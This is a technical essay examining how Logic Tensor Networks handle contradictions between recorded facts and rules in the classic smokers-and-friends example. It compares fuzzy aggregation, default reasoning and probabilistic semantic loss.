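Two of the other scores also overstate what the network learned. Symmetry scored 0.90, although five of the twelve friendships were still one-sided. "Everyone has a friend" scored 1.0, even though l's highest friendship value with anyone in the second group was 0.15. The trainable function that supplies a typical friend can satisfy the rule for l.

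Averaging over many instances dilutes a single violation's effect on training as well as on the reported score. With a harmonic mean H over n instances, the slope of the rule's score with respect to an instance of value x is H²/(nx²). The instances for f and for g to h both have the value 0.38, but the slope is about 0.32 for f, counting all fourteen people, and 0.10 for g to h. If training used the same means as the reconstruction, the pressure to repair the cancer rule's violation, at f, was about three times as strong.

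### Leaving out the trivial instances

Badreddine and colleagues introduced a guarded quantifier, which scores a rule only on the objects that meet a condition. This would suit the cancer rule, since the knowledge base records who smokes. To use it for the spreading rule, one would first have to apply symmetry to settle the other direction of each friendship, because a guard's condition must be either true or false.

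Delplanque, Genevès and Layaïda (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, build this restriction into a general measure, the Rule Violation Score. The score is the share of a rule's instances that the data refute, counting only instances whose premise holds and whose conclusion the data confirm or refute. On the recorded facts about the fourteen people, both rules score one half. Two of the four smokers whose health is on record do not have cancer, and four of the eight recorded friendships from a smoker to someone else lead to a non-smoker.

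*Reduced Implication-bias Logic Loss for Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2022) uses the term "implication bias" for the incentive to satisfy a rule by lowering a premise that is already close to false, and finds it throughout neuro-symbolic systems based on fuzzy logic. The 2016 results may show this bias in one case. Among the failed instances, only the one from n to m relies on a friendship that the knowledge base does not record in that direction. The network gave that friendship 0.69, which left the instance at 0.61, the mildest violation. But it gave h's friendship with g only 0.72, although the spreading rule provides no reason to lower it, so the low value for n and m may be unrelated to the conflict.

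### The later rerun

Badreddine and colleagues repeated the experiment with their smaller networks, five numbers per person, and product operators. They trained for 1,000 epochs, or passes through the knowledge base. They changed the second group only by swapping the names i and j, so it contains the same conflicts.

The new aggregator, the mean of the error, lets the user decide how much dilution to allow. If k of a rule's n instances fall short of 1 by an amount e and all the others are fully true, the rule's score falls short by

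e × (k/n)^(1/p)

Adding only trivially true instances until there are a hundred times as many therefore divides the shortfall by 100 when p = 1, by 10 when p = 2 and by about 2 when p = 6. Badreddine and colleagues used p = 6 for the rules that nobody is their own friend and that friendship is symmetric, because they expected no exceptions to either. They used p = 2 for the other rules, where exceptions were acceptable. These choices were sensible given what the rules mean, but they put the strictest setting on the two rules that no recorded fact contradicts and left the spreading rule with a diluted score.

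The network again predicted cancer for the smokers in the second group, about whose health it had no facts. It slightly altered the recorded facts about f and g, and it only partly satisfied the spreading rule. Badreddine and colleagues now describe this rule as incompatible with many of the facts, which is a better diagnosis than the 2016 one. They say that satisfying it further would have lowered the knowledge base's overall satisfaction. That is true of any rule left unsatisfied at a maximum, so it doesn't explain why this rule in particular was not fully satisfied.

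The added sixth rule, that whoever does not have cancer does not smoke, may be part of the answer. Under the Reichenbach implication, its value for each person is 1 − (1 − c) + (1 − c)(1 − s), which simplifies to 1 − s + sc, the same value as "if x smokes, x has cancer". Apart from the tiny shifts in the stable operators, the sixth rule therefore adds no information and only makes the cancer rule count twice in the final average, while the spreading rule counts once.

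After training, they also queried two formulas that were not in the knowledge base. "Whoever has cancer smokes" approached true, and "if either of two people has cancer, they are friends" approached false. They set p = 5 for these queries, reasoning that exceptions should matter more in querying than in training. Both answers are reasonable, since the first formula matches the records, where a and e both smoke, and the second would be absurd if true. They also reduced the five numbers per person to two dimensions and found that a straight line seemed to separate smokers from non-smokers, and likewise people with cancer from those without. Training had adjusted these numbers to make those predictions, so the separation mainly confirms that the fit succeeded.

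This way of scoring rules is still in use. *NeSySpec* (2026), an LTN system that audits aircraft specifications, computes "for all" as the mean of the error, although it also keeps a separate truth value for each rule when producing a verdict. The separate values make it possible to spot one failing rule among many, but a few failures within a rule can still be obscured by averaging over a large number of instances.

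### Success without known answers

Serafini and d'Avila Garcez state two criteria for judging their results. The recorded facts should have truth values close to 1, and the completed facts should match expectations.

The first criterion fits awkwardly with the purpose of the experiment. They had argued that the facts must have different and unknown degrees of truth, and the first of their three tasks was to find those degrees. If "f smokes" were really only half true, a network that gave it a value of 0.5 would score worse on the criterion than one that left it at 1. The criterion makes sense as a check that satisfying the rules has not pulled the network too far from the data. The network passed that check fairly well, with values of 0.81 or higher for both the positive and negative facts. But the criterion cannot show that 0.81 is a better degree of truth for "f smokes" than 0.6 or 1.

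The second criterion depends on whose expectation counts. For friendships, symmetry is a standard most people would accept, and the network met it in thirty-seven of forty-two cases. For cancer, the expectation comes from the rule itself. Nobody knows whether i or n has cancer, because the people are invented and the knowledge base doesn't record it. The nearest evidence is the first group, where two of the four smokers have cancer and two do not, so a cautious forecaster would have put both i and n near one half. The network gave them 0.86, about the same as a and e, whose cancer is a recorded fact. These predictions show that the network follows the rule where no recorded fact contradicts it, but they are not evidence that the network is accurate.

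In real data too, a system can be more accurate than another while breaking the rules more often. Delplanque and colleagues compared several systems on a knowledge graph of family relationships. CompGCN, a neural network without explicit rules, tended to rank the correct answer higher than UniKER, which combines embeddings with rules. But CompGCN's predictions broke each strict rule 426 times on average, against about 63 for UniKER. For rules that have exceptions, Delplanque and colleagues divide the rate at which predictions contradict the rule by the rate at which the data do. Predictions that broke the cancer rule as often as the recorded smokers do would score 1. The predictions for i and n never break it, so they would score a perfect 0, which is a reason for suspicion here because some of the recorded smokers do break it.

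Standard held-out testing would have been fairer, and it was possible even with fourteen people. One could hide the fact that f does not have cancer, train the network again, and compare its prediction with the record. Nothing else in the knowledge base would oppose the cancer rule, so the rule would raise f's value as it did for i and n, and the prediction would probably be wrong.

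## Must the facts be treated as uncertain?

Serafini and d'Avila Garcez take only two sentences to argue that the facts must have different, unknown degrees of truth. With its unstated steps filled in, the argument runs:

1. The facts and rules together are classically inconsistent.
2. An inconsistent set of statements is useless for inference.
3. Every fact and every rule should stay in the knowledge base.
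4. Therefore, the facts have different, unknown degrees of truth.

Step 1 is correct provided that each rule applies to everybody without exception. Step 2 is correct for classical deduction because of explosion, although some other logics draw limited conclusions from contradictory statements.

The word "stay" in step 3 is ambiguous. If it means "stay fully true", degrees of truth don't help, because no choice of values makes "f smokes", "f does not have cancer" and "if f smokes, f has cancer" all fully true. But degrees of truth do allow every statement to stay partly true. With the Łukasiewicz operators, for example, all three can have the value 2/3. That is enough to stop the explosion, because a grounding gives "k has cancer" a single value and its negation 1 minus that value, so the two can't both be close to 1.

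Even then, step 4 doesn't follow, because the rules could lose truth instead of the facts. The premises also give no reason for the facts to have different values from one another. If every recorded fact had the value 0.5, all five rules could be fully true under the Łukasiewicz operators, but the result would be useless because each fact would be as true as its negation. Yet keeping the cancer rule fully true always requires lowering the facts' values by about this much, because the values of "f smokes" and "f does not have cancer" must then add up to no more than 1.

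In the later paper, Badreddine and colleagues draw a weaker conclusion. They point out that f smokes but doesn't have cancer, which makes the knowledge base unsatisfiable, and infer that a fuzzy approach is important. They let any formula be partially true, partly because real domains contain exceptions. They don't claim that the facts in particular are uncertain.

### Four reasons why a fact and a rule can conflict

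Plenty of smokers don't have cancer. If f is one of them, both recorded facts about f are fully true and the rule is wrong, since a single counterexample refutes a statement about everybody. Serafini and d'Avila Garcez blame the cancer rule when they discuss their results, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that the facts are uncertain. People who say "smoking causes cancer" usually mean that smoking raises the risk, which is compatible with any number of smokers without cancer. The contradiction about f appears only when someone translates that claim into the stronger rule "whoever smokes has cancer".

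Still, f's record could be wrong. A fact and a rule can conflict for at least four reasons, and each calls for a different remedy. The reason also affects what one should predict about i, a smoker whose health is not on record.

| Cause of the conflict | What is true of f | Remedy | Prediction for i |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording error | f has cancer, or does not smoke | Correct the fact | i has cancer |
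| Vague predicate | f smokes to some extent | Give the fact a degree of truth | Depends on how much i smokes |
| Rule with exceptions | f smokes and is healthy, unlike most smokers | Keep the fact and exempt f from the rule | i has cancer, unless someone finds otherwise |
| False rule | f smokes and is healthy, like many smokers | Revise or drop the rule | None from this rule |

Recording errors happen, and the 2016 listing of g as both a smoker and a non-smoker is almost certainly one. When the rule is right and the record is wrong, a system should move the fact's value towards the rule. In *Logic Tensor Networks for Semantic Image Interpretation*, Donadello, Serafini and d'Avila Garcez (2017) trained LTNs to recognise objects and their parts in photographs, adding more and more wrong labels to the training data. They found that logical rules made the system more robust to these errors.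 But a value such as 0.81 then measures doubt about the record. It can't be the correct degree of truth, because the correct entry is either "yes" or "no".

Degrees of truth are most natural for vague predicates, such as whether a sensor reading is high, two entities are similar or a protein is highly expressed. These examples come from *Hinge-Loss Markov Random Fields and Probabilistic Soft Logic* (2015), which describes another system that combines rules with values between 0 and 1. Smoking and friendship can also be vague, since someone may smoke only at parties or be more of an acquaintance than a friend.

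Vagueness could resolve the conflict about b. Suppose that "a smokes" has the value 1 and that both "a is a friend of b" and "b smokes" have the value 0.3. The premise of the spreading rule then has the value 1 + 0.3 − 1 = 0.3, which is no higher than the value of the conclusion, so the rule is fully true for a and b. Vagueness about smoking doesn't resolve the conflict about f unless cancer is also a matter of degree. If "f has cancer" is completely false, the cancer rule is fully true for f only if "f smokes" is completely false too.

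It is harder to tell a rule with exceptions from a false rule. Two of the four smokers whose health is on record don't have cancer. That is a lot of exceptions for a rule that is supposed to hold normally, but four people are too few to show whether the rule is false. If it is, it should be removed. *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Predictive Process Monitoring via Two-Stage Logic Tensor Networks* (2026) combines an LTN with rule pruning, but still uses the mean of the error to evaluate "for all".

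*FOLD-TR* (2022) describes programs that learn two-part rules, such as "x flies if x is a bird, unless x is a penguin", and names the ability to tell exceptions from noise as an advantage of such rules. Exceptions often share a property, such as being a penguin, that can go into the "unless" part, whereas random errors usually don't.

This method can't separate f from the smokers with cancer. Both e and f smoke. Once friendship is symmetric, both are also friends of a and of each other, and neither has any other recorded friend. Yet only e has cancer. Any "unless" clause about smoking and friendship that exempts f would also exempt e. The knowledge base therefore doesn't contain the information needed to decide whether f's record is an error, an exception or evidence against the rule.

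### Rules that hold normally

Long before LTN, logicians had a way to handle exceptions without changing any facts. In classical logic, adding a premise never removes a conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) covers logics in which it can, so one draws conclusions tentatively and may withdraw them after learning more. Reiter (1979) proposed one of the best-known of these logics in *A Logic for Default Reasoning*. Reiter's survey *On Reasoning by Default* treats both exceptions and the closed-world assumption as kinds of default.

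*Know your exceptions* (2024) divides a default rule into a prerequisite, a justification and a conclusion. If we know the prerequisite, and the justification is consistent with everything else we know, we may draw the conclusion. In the paper's example, Tweety and Chilly are birds, Chilly doesn't fly, and birds fly by default. We may conclude that Tweety flies. The fact that Chilly doesn't fly blocks the same conclusion for Chilly, without creating a contradiction.

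The two rules that cause trouble among the fourteen people become:

- If x smokes, and it is consistent to assume that x has cancer, conclude that x has cancer.
- If x smokes and is a friend of y, and it is consistent to assume that y smokes, conclude that y smokes.

The other three rules can stay strict. The knowledge base has no information about the health of i and n, so the first default implies that both have cancer. The records of f and g block that conclusion for them. The second default adds nothing, because the knowledge base already records who smokes. It doesn't apply to b, so the chain of deductions that made everyone in the first group a smoker never starts.

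All the facts keep the value 1, and the conclusions about i and n match those of the 2016 network, which gave both people 0.86 for cancer. For k, who doesn't smoke, the network gave "k has cancer" the value 0.34, whereas the defaults give no conclusion either way. If someone later records that i is healthy, the default conclusion about i disappears and nothing else changes.

Defaults also keep an exception for one person from affecting conclusions about others. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tests this principle with a problem in which the default is that heavy blocks are on the table, blocks A and B are heavy, and A may be an exception. It should still follow that B is on the table. The 2016 network didn't keep its exceptions separate, since even the facts about k and l lost some of their truth.

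Another option is to write the exceptions into the rule. *Continual Reasoning* (Kyriakopoulos and d'Avila Garcez, 2023) discusses two ways to do this. The first is to list the exceptions, as in "birds that are not penguins fly", but the list grows with each new exception, such as ostriches. The second is to write "birds that are not abnormal fly" and state separately which birds are abnormal. In the smokers example, f and g would then be the only abnormal people. Kyriakopoulos and d'Avila Garcez object that this doesn't adapt well to exceptions to exceptions, such as a super-penguin that can fly.

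Default reasoning has other drawbacks. Rules can conflict. For example, birds fly by default, but penguins are birds and don't fly. *Extending Automated Deduction for Commonsense Reasoning* (2020) gives the more specific rule priority, which is the common solution. It also suggests treating every rule with a confidence below 1 as a default. Checking consistency can take a lot of computation, and *Reasoning in Neurosymbolic AI* (2025) notes that some non-monotonic logics are undecidable, so no program can answer every question about what follows in them. It adds that language models do much better than logical formalisations on tests of common sense.

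Defaults also don't account for how common the exceptions are. The cancer default would give the same answer about i even if ninety-nine of a hundred recorded smokers were healthy. It applies the rule "smokers normally have cancer" without testing whether that is true.

### How LTN treats exceptions

LTN's developers often describe its rules as if they were defaults. Serafini and d'Avila Garcez write that friendship is "normally" symmetric, and Badreddine and colleagues use the spreading rule to express that friends of smokers are normally smokers. Donadello and colleagues explicitly read the rule that every cat has a tail as "normally, every cat has a tail" if the data include a cat without one. They score "for all" with a mean because, with the minimum, a single tailless cat would make the rule false. *Compensating Supervision Incompleteness with Prior Knowledge in Semantic Image Interpretation*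 (2019) takes the same approach for photographs, where an object may hide the part that a rule requires.

Badreddine and colleagues suggest that a rule scored with a low exponent p is in effect a claim that something holds for some objects, and that a higher p may make it a claim about most objects.

If a rule's truth value is the mean over its instances, every fact can stay fully true. Suppose all the recorded facts have the value 1, and i and n have cancer. The cancer rule then holds for twelve of the fourteen people, so its arithmetic mean is 0.86. The spreading rule fails in five of its 196 instances, so its mean is 0.97. If the knowledge base required a value of 1 for the facts and the other three rules, but only 0.8 for these two, it would be satisfiable with no uncertain facts. The 2016 conclusion therefore doesn't follow, even if we accept fuzzy logic.

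However, a mean differs from a default because it specifies how many exceptions to tolerate but not which individuals they are. Training can still improve the score by changing the facts about f. Kyriakopoulos and d'Avila Garcez tried to get closer to default reasoning by training an LTN in stages. At each stage, the system learned some new statements and rehearsed a random sample of earlier ones so that it wouldn't forget them.

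They tested this on birds and penguins. In the second stage, the network learned that birds fly and that penguins are birds, and it inferred that penguins fly. In the third, it learned that penguins don't fly. At first, the value of "normal birds fly" also fell sharply, because the network did not yet distinguish the two kinds of bird. Rehearsal raised it again, while the value for penguins fell towards zero. Staged training did better than learning everything at once, but one run with a less successful order classified penguins as normal birds, and the system mostly failed to learn about the super-penguin.

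They also trained the system on the smokers in three ways, and the satisfaction of the cancer rule depended heavily on the order:

| Training order | Satisfaction of the cancer rule |
|---|---|
| Everything at once | 71.5% |
| One predicate at a time | 80.6% |
| Facts first, then more general rules | 97.8% |

Kyriakopoulos and d'Avila Garcez count the 97.8% as an improvement, but it may have come from lowering the truth values of recorded facts. If they used the same operators as Badreddine and colleagues, whose knowledge base they adopted, a score of 97.8% over fourteen people means that the shortfalls of all the instances add up to at most 0.31. At least one of f and g must therefore have a shortfall of 0.154 or less. Under the Reichenbach implication, the shortfall is the value of "smokes" multiplied by the value of "does not have cancer", so at least one of that person's two recorded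 facts must have ended below 0.4. That would be right if the record were wrong, but if the person were an exception, default reasoning would keep both facts and not apply the rule.

### Degrees as a computing device

A defender of LTN could reply that its degrees of truth aren't meant to describe f. Searching every combination of true and false is slow, and gradients don't exist for values that can only be 0 or 1. Allowing values in between makes the search practical, just as an engineer might calculate with 2.4 bridges before deciding to build two.

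*Hinge-Loss Markov Random Fields and Probabilistic Soft Logic* gives this reply a mathematical basis by showing that three different problems lead to the same optimisation problem. The first is to find the true-or-false assignment that satisfies as many weighted statements as possible, with fractions allowed to make the calculation easier. The second is to approximate the most probable state of a model in which everything is true or false. The third is to satisfy statements about vague concepts in Łukasiewicz logic. A result of 0.67 for "f smokes" could therefore mean that f is a moderate smoker, or that smoking is a yes-or-no matter that the calculation has left unresolved.

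The 2016 experiment fits the reply quite well. Serafini and d'Avila Garcez entered every fact as fully true, and the lower values came only from training. Rounding the trained values to 0 or 1 restores all the recorded facts, including both facts about f. The cancer rule then fails for f and g, so the rounded values are consistent with the objection that the facts are true and the rule is false.

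But defending the method this way means giving up the argument's conclusion. If the degrees are only a device, the facts have no unknown degrees of truth. The first task that Serafini and d'Avila Garcez set for the network, to find those degrees, then has no correct answer, and the numbers must come from somewhere other than the facts about f.

### Three statements about one person

The smallest contradiction in the knowledge base shows where the numbers come from. Let s be the value of "f smokes" and c the value of "f has cancer". With the Łukasiewicz operators, as noted earlier, the values of the two facts and the rule for f add up to 2 when s is at least c, so their errors, meaning their distances from full truth, add up to 1. When c is larger than s, the rule has no error, but the errors of the two facts add up to 1 − s + c, which is more than 1. The total error is therefore never less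 than 1, and every answer in which s is at least c reaches that minimum.

| Possible answer | f smokes | f does not have cancer | Rule for f | Sum of errors | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rule fails for f | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| f has cancer after all | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| f does not smoke after all | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both facts are half true | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
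| Values from the 2016 network | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.38 | 1 | 0.46 |
| Equal shares | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.33 |

The 2016 definition of best satisfiability adds up absolute errors, so for these three statements it ranks all six answers equally. Those answers include every diagnosis in the earlier table: a failed rule, two kinds of recording error and a pair of vague facts.

The rest of the knowledge base removes some of the ties. Suppose everyone else's facts keep the value 1. Because f's friends a and e both smoke, lowering "f smokes" also adds an error to two instances of the spreading rule, so the total error is lowest when "f smokes" stays at 1. But "f does not have cancer" and the cancer rule remain tied, and the choice between them matters most for predicting the health of i and n.

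Squaring the errors produces a single answer. Three numbers that add up to 1 have the smallest sum of squares when they are equal, so each error is 1/3 and each statement has the value 2/3. The split is equal only because squaring penalizes one large error more than several small ones with the same total, not because of any new information about f. If f's record contains an error, or f is a genuine exception, the right answer is one of the first three rows, and squaring the errors ranks all three last.

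*Hinge-Loss Markov Random Fields and Probabilistic Soft Logic* uses a similar example to justify squaring the errors. Two options exclude each other, and the evidence supports one at 0.9 and the other at 0.6. With absolute errors, any value from 0.4 to 0.9 is equally good for the better-supported option, even though 0.4 would rank it below the other. With squared errors, the only solution is 0.65 for the better-supported option and 0.35 for the other. This result is sensible when the numbers represent the strength of the evidence. For f, however, all three statements enter at full strength, so the result can't reflect differences in evidence.

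Weights also break the tie, but with absolute errors, a small change in one weight can reverse the result. Since the three errors must add up to at least 1, the total weighted error is smallest when the whole error falls on the statement with the lowest weight. Suppose the two facts have weight 1 and the rule 0.9. Both facts are then fully true and the rule fails completely for f. If the weight of "f does not have cancer" drops to 0.8, the rule becomes fully true and that fact completely false, so f is now classified as having cancer. *Hinge-loss Markov Random Fields* (2013) describes the general pattern, in which some linear terms overrule others, whereas squared terms average their influences.

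With squared errors, each statement's error is inversely proportional to its weight. The same change of weight then lowers "f does not have cancer" only from 0.68 to 0.63. Squared errors would give f the same values as the 2016 network did if each fact weighed about three times as much as the instance of the rule. Serafini and d'Avila Garcez didn't set such weights, but averaging the instance with the rule's other instances had a similar effect.

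The choice of implication also matters. With Reichenbach's implication, the rule's error is s(1 − c), and the absolute errors add up to 1 + c(1 − s). This total is lowest when at least one of the two facts is fully true, which rules out the equal split that the Łukasiewicz operators allow. Squared errors and the mean of the error with p = 2 share a single best point, where each fact has a value of about 0.68, the solution of t³ + t = 1, and the rule has a value of about 0.53. The rule loses more truth than either fact, even though all three statements count equally. Its error is the product of the two facts' values, which is smaller than either value, so a large loss of truth in the rule comes with smaller losses in the facts.

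All these results come from the same three statements, which imply only that they can't all be fully true. Either degrees of truth or default rules are enough to make the knowledge base usable, and default rules leave the facts unchanged. If a system does use degrees, the loss function, the weights and the implication determine how much the degree of truth of f's record is lowered. Only more information about f, or about smokers in general, could show whether it should have been lowered at all.

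## Degree of truth, probability and ignorance

The calculations about f show how a system can arrive at a value such as 0.67, but not what that value measures. Suppose a system gives "f smokes" the value 0.5. People read such a number in at least four ways:

- f smokes only at parties, so the statement is half true. Someone who knew everything about f's habits would still answer 0.5.
- f either smokes or doesn't, and the chances are even. This is a probability, and asking f would move it to 0 or 1.
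- A network's output, which people call its confidence, happens to be 0.5. Whether half of the statements with that score are true is an empirical question, and only recorded cases can answer it.
- Nobody knows anything about f, and 0.5 is the middle of the scale.

A single number represents ignorance badly. Suppose 0.5 means "no information", and we don't know whether k smokes or has cancer. Multiplying the two values gives "k smokes and k has cancer" a value of 0.25, as if we had evidence against it. Logical Neural Networks avoid this by keeping a lower and an upper bound on each statement's truth value, which are 0 and 1 for an unknown statement.

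### Why the parts don't determine a probability

In fuzzy logic, the truth values of a statement's parts determine the truth value of the whole. *Fuzzy Logic*, by Cintula, Fermüller and Noguera, calls this truth-functionality and describes fuzzy logic as a way to reason with vague statements such as "Petr is young". Probability is not truth-functional. Let A be "b smokes", with probability 0.5. "A and A" means the same as A, so its probability is also 0.5. "A and not A" can't happen, so its probability is 0. In both cases the two parts each have probability 0.5, so no function of those two probabilities alone can give both answers.

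| With A at 0.5 | A and not A | A and A | A or not A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Łukasiewicz | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Product | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Gödel | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

*The Paradoxical Success of Fuzzy Logic* (Elkan, 1994) gives the only limits that always hold for the probability that two statements are both true. If the statements have probabilities p and q, this probability is at least p + q − 1 (or 0, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of p and q. The lower limit is the Łukasiewicz "and", and the upper limit is the Gödel "and". The product of p and q lies between them and is correct when the statements are independent, meaning that learning whether one is true does not change the probability of the other. Each fuzzy "and" therefore gives the correct probability under one assumption about how the statements overlap, but a fuzzy system applies the same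 assumption to every pair.

The 2016 network gives k a value of 0.14 for smoking and 0.34 for cancer. If these were probabilities and the cancer rule were certain, the probability that k both smokes and has cancer would be 0.14. The Łukasiewicz "and", which treats them as degrees of truth, gives 0.

The LTN literature mixes these readings. Badreddine and colleagues describe a formula's value as the system's degree of confidence in it, but compute that value with fuzzy operators. They also call Markov logic a fuzzy approach, though it is labelled probabilistic in the code released with their paper. The second label is correct, since Markov logic defines a probability distribution over possible worlds. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* that restricting a network's output to the range of a probability,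 0 to 1, doesn't make the network combine its inputs as probabilities.

### Elkan's objection and the replies

Elkan (1993) had already argued, in an earlier version with the same title, that fuzzy logic collapses into ordinary two-valued logic. The argument uses the Gödel "and" and "or" with the usual "not", and assumes that logically equivalent statements have equal values. Here are two classically equivalent ways to write "if f smokes, f has cancer":

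- It is not the case that f smokes and doesn't have cancer.
- f has cancer, or f neither smokes nor has cancer.

Suppose "f smokes" has the value 0.3 and "f has cancer" has the value 0.4. The first version then has the value 1 − min(0.3, 0.6) = 0.7, and the second has the value max(0.4, min(0.7, 0.6)) = 0.6. The assumptions require these to be equal, so the two statements cannot have the values 0.3 and 0.4. Elkan repeats the argument for the other implications between two statements and their negations. Together, these show that any two statements have either the same value or values that add up to 1, so if one statement is fully true, every other must be fully true or fully false.

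Dubois and Prade, who had proved a similar result years before, replied that Elkan's notion of equivalence was too strong for fuzzy logic. Elkan accepts that the collapse disappears if one admits only the equivalences that hold for minimum, maximum and complement, but objects that these allow only restricted reasoning. Chandrasekaran, in a response printed with the 1994 version, finds it formally reasonable to give up classical equivalence but doubts that the resulting logic would be easy to work with.

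For LTN, the theorem is a reason to word rules carefully. Switching between Elkan's two equivalent versions would change the rule's score from 0.82 to 0.65 with product operators, and from 1 to 0.7 with Łukasiewicz operators. LTN's degrees of truth don't collapse to two values, because training never replaces a formula with an equivalent one.

Dubois and Prade's more lasting contribution was to separate degrees of truth from degrees of uncertainty. Degrees of truth apply to gradual statements, and a compound statement's degree may be determined by the degrees of its parts. Degrees of uncertainty apply to statements that are either true or false, and no calculus can compute them from the parts for every connective. An example from deSilva and Attikiouzel, who also responded to Elkan, illustrates the difference. John Doe's plane has crashed, and there is no news of survivors. A fuzzy system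 that assigns 0.5 to "John Doe is alive" must also assign 0.5 to "John Doe is both dead and alive". A sensible person would say "I don't know" to the first statement and "impossible" to the second. Baldness, however, is a matter of degree, so "half true" might be a good answer to both "John Doe is bald" and "John Doe is both bald and not bald".

Elkan also cites a search of a database of more than 1.3 million papers, which found no deployed expert system that relied mainly on fuzzy logic to reason about uncertainty, although fuzzy controllers for cameras and car transmissions were doing well. Elkan attributes the controllers' success to small sets of rules, no chaining of conclusions, and numbers that engineers or learning algorithms tune until the device works. Tuning can make up for arbitrary operators within a limited domain, so this success is weak evidence that the operators are the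 right ones. The same is true of good results from an LTN, because LTN also tunes its numbers.

In *Elkan's 'Paradox' and the Correctness of Fuzzy Logic*, Serchuk rejects the distinction between controllers and expert systems, but adds that defenders of fuzzy logic still have to show why it is a good model of vagueness or uncertainty. The calculus sometimes hardly matters, as in an experiment Chandrasekaran recalls with Mycin, a medical expert system. Researchers made its uncertainty numbers much coarser, and it solved the same cases equally well. Its knowledge base supported the right diagnoses so strongly that small differences in the numbers had no effect. In the conflict about f, by contrast, the outcome depends on the numbers.

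### Six of eight people, or two of four smokers

Even with probabilities, "smoking causes cancer" can have two different scores. Pick someone at random from the first group. The implication "if x smokes, x has cancer" holds for six of the eight people, so its probability is 0.75. But only two of the four smokers have cancer, so the conditional probability of cancer given smoking is 0.5. The two numbers are related as follows:

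P(if S then C) = 1 − P(S) × (1 − P(C given S)) = 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75

The implication is never less probable than the conditional, because every non-smoker satisfies it. The opposite rule, "if x smokes, x does not have cancer", also has probability 0.75 here, since it holds for the four non-smokers and for f and g. The conditional probabilities of cancer and no cancer given smoking are 0.5 each and, unlike the probabilities of the two implications, must add up to 1.

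The two measures also differ for the rule's contrapositive, "If x does not have cancer, x does not smoke." This is the same implication in another form and again scores 0.75, but the corresponding conditional probability is two-thirds, because four of the six people without cancer don't smoke.

The choice affects the prediction for i, a smoker with no health record. Reading the rule's 0.75 as a smoker's risk gives i a 75% chance of cancer, but the records support 50%. The 0.75 applies to a person about whom we know only that they belong to the group. Learning that the person smokes rules out the four non-smokers, for whom the rule holds trivially. With an arithmetic mean, LTN's ordinary quantifier gives the rule a score of 0.75, and its guarded quantifier gives it 0.5.

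### How probabilistic systems score a formula

Some neuro-symbolic systems do without fuzzy operators. A network outputs a probability for each basic fact, and the system considers every possible world, meaning every way of making the basic facts true or false. van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024), in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*, define the probability of a formula as the total probability of the worlds in which it holds. With "f smokes" at 0.8 and "f has cancer" at 0.3, the worlds are:

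| World | Probability | Cancer rule for f |
|---|---|---|
| f smokes and has cancer | 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 | holds |
| f smokes, no cancer | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 | fails |
| f has cancer, does not smoke | 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 | holds |
| neither | 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 | holds |

The rule's probability is 0.24 + 0.06 + 0.14 = 0.44. The Reichenbach implication gave the same value because both methods treat the facts as independent and each fact occurs only once. The methods can give different values when a fact is repeated. For example, "f smokes and f does not smoke" is true in no world, so its probability is 0, but the product operators give it 0.16.

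Semantic loss is the negative logarithm of the formula's probability, and training minimizes it. DeepProbLog, which adds neural networks to a probabilistic programming language, trains in the same way. *On Improving Neurosymbolic Learning by Exploiting the Representation Space* (Naik, Tsamoura and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two images of digits whose sum is 8. The classifier's score for each digit becomes the probability of a fact such as "the first image shows a 3". Nine pairs of digits add up to 8, so the system multiplies the two scores in each pair and adds the nine products.

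Exact probabilities are hard to compute. The fourteen people have 224 basic facts (14 about smoking, 14 about cancer and 196 about friendship), which gives about 2.7 × 10⁶⁷ worlds. Systems can avoid listing every world by compiling a formula into a circuit, but Marra and colleagues note that the circuit can grow exponentially with the size of the formula.

Nor does probability make the contradiction disappear. No world contains both recorded facts about f and satisfies the cancer rule, so their joint probability is 0 for any network, and the semantic loss is infinite. The usual alternative is to add the losses for the labels and the rule. With equal weights, the total is

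−log P(f smokes) − log P(f has no cancer) − log P(rule for f)

The loss is smallest when the rule's probability is 0.5 and the probabilities of the two facts multiply to 0.5. Both facts can have a probability of about 0.71, or one can be certain and the other can have a probability of 0.5. Minimizing the loss therefore determines the rule's probability, but not which fact about f to doubt.

### The dispute over independence

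The probabilities in the table of worlds come from multiplying the probability of smoking by the probability of cancer. Most probabilistic systems multiply the probabilities of all basic facts in this way, treating the facts as independent once the input is known. The network then outputs one number for each of n facts instead of one for each of 2ⁿ worlds.

van Krieken and colleagues argued in 2024 that this prevents a system from expressing ordinary kinds of doubt. Their example is a traffic light that can't show red and green together. If r and g are the probabilities of the two lights being on, the constraint has probability 1 − rg, which reaches 1 only if r or g is 0. Training on the constraint therefore pushes the network to rule out one of the lights, even without evidence about which. They prove a general version. An independent model satisfies a formula with certainty only if it gives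 some facts probability 0 or 1, and those facts alone guarantee the formula.

The cancer rule has the same problem. Suppose we don't know whether k smokes, but are sure that k has cancer if k smokes. We might give probability 0.5 to "k smokes and has cancer" and 0.5 to "k neither smokes nor has cancer". A model that treats the two facts as independent, with probability 0.5 for each, gives 0.25 to "k smokes but doesn't have cancer", which the rule forbids. Such a model can make the rule certain only by giving probability 0 to "k smokes" or probability 1 to "k has cancer".

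One possible remedy is to compute the independent probabilities first and then exclude the forbidden worlds. With r and g at 0.5, the three remaining traffic-light worlds each have a probability of one third, which is a reasonable way to represent doubt. But van Krieken and colleagues point out that training on semantic loss still pushes the original probabilities towards 0 and 1.

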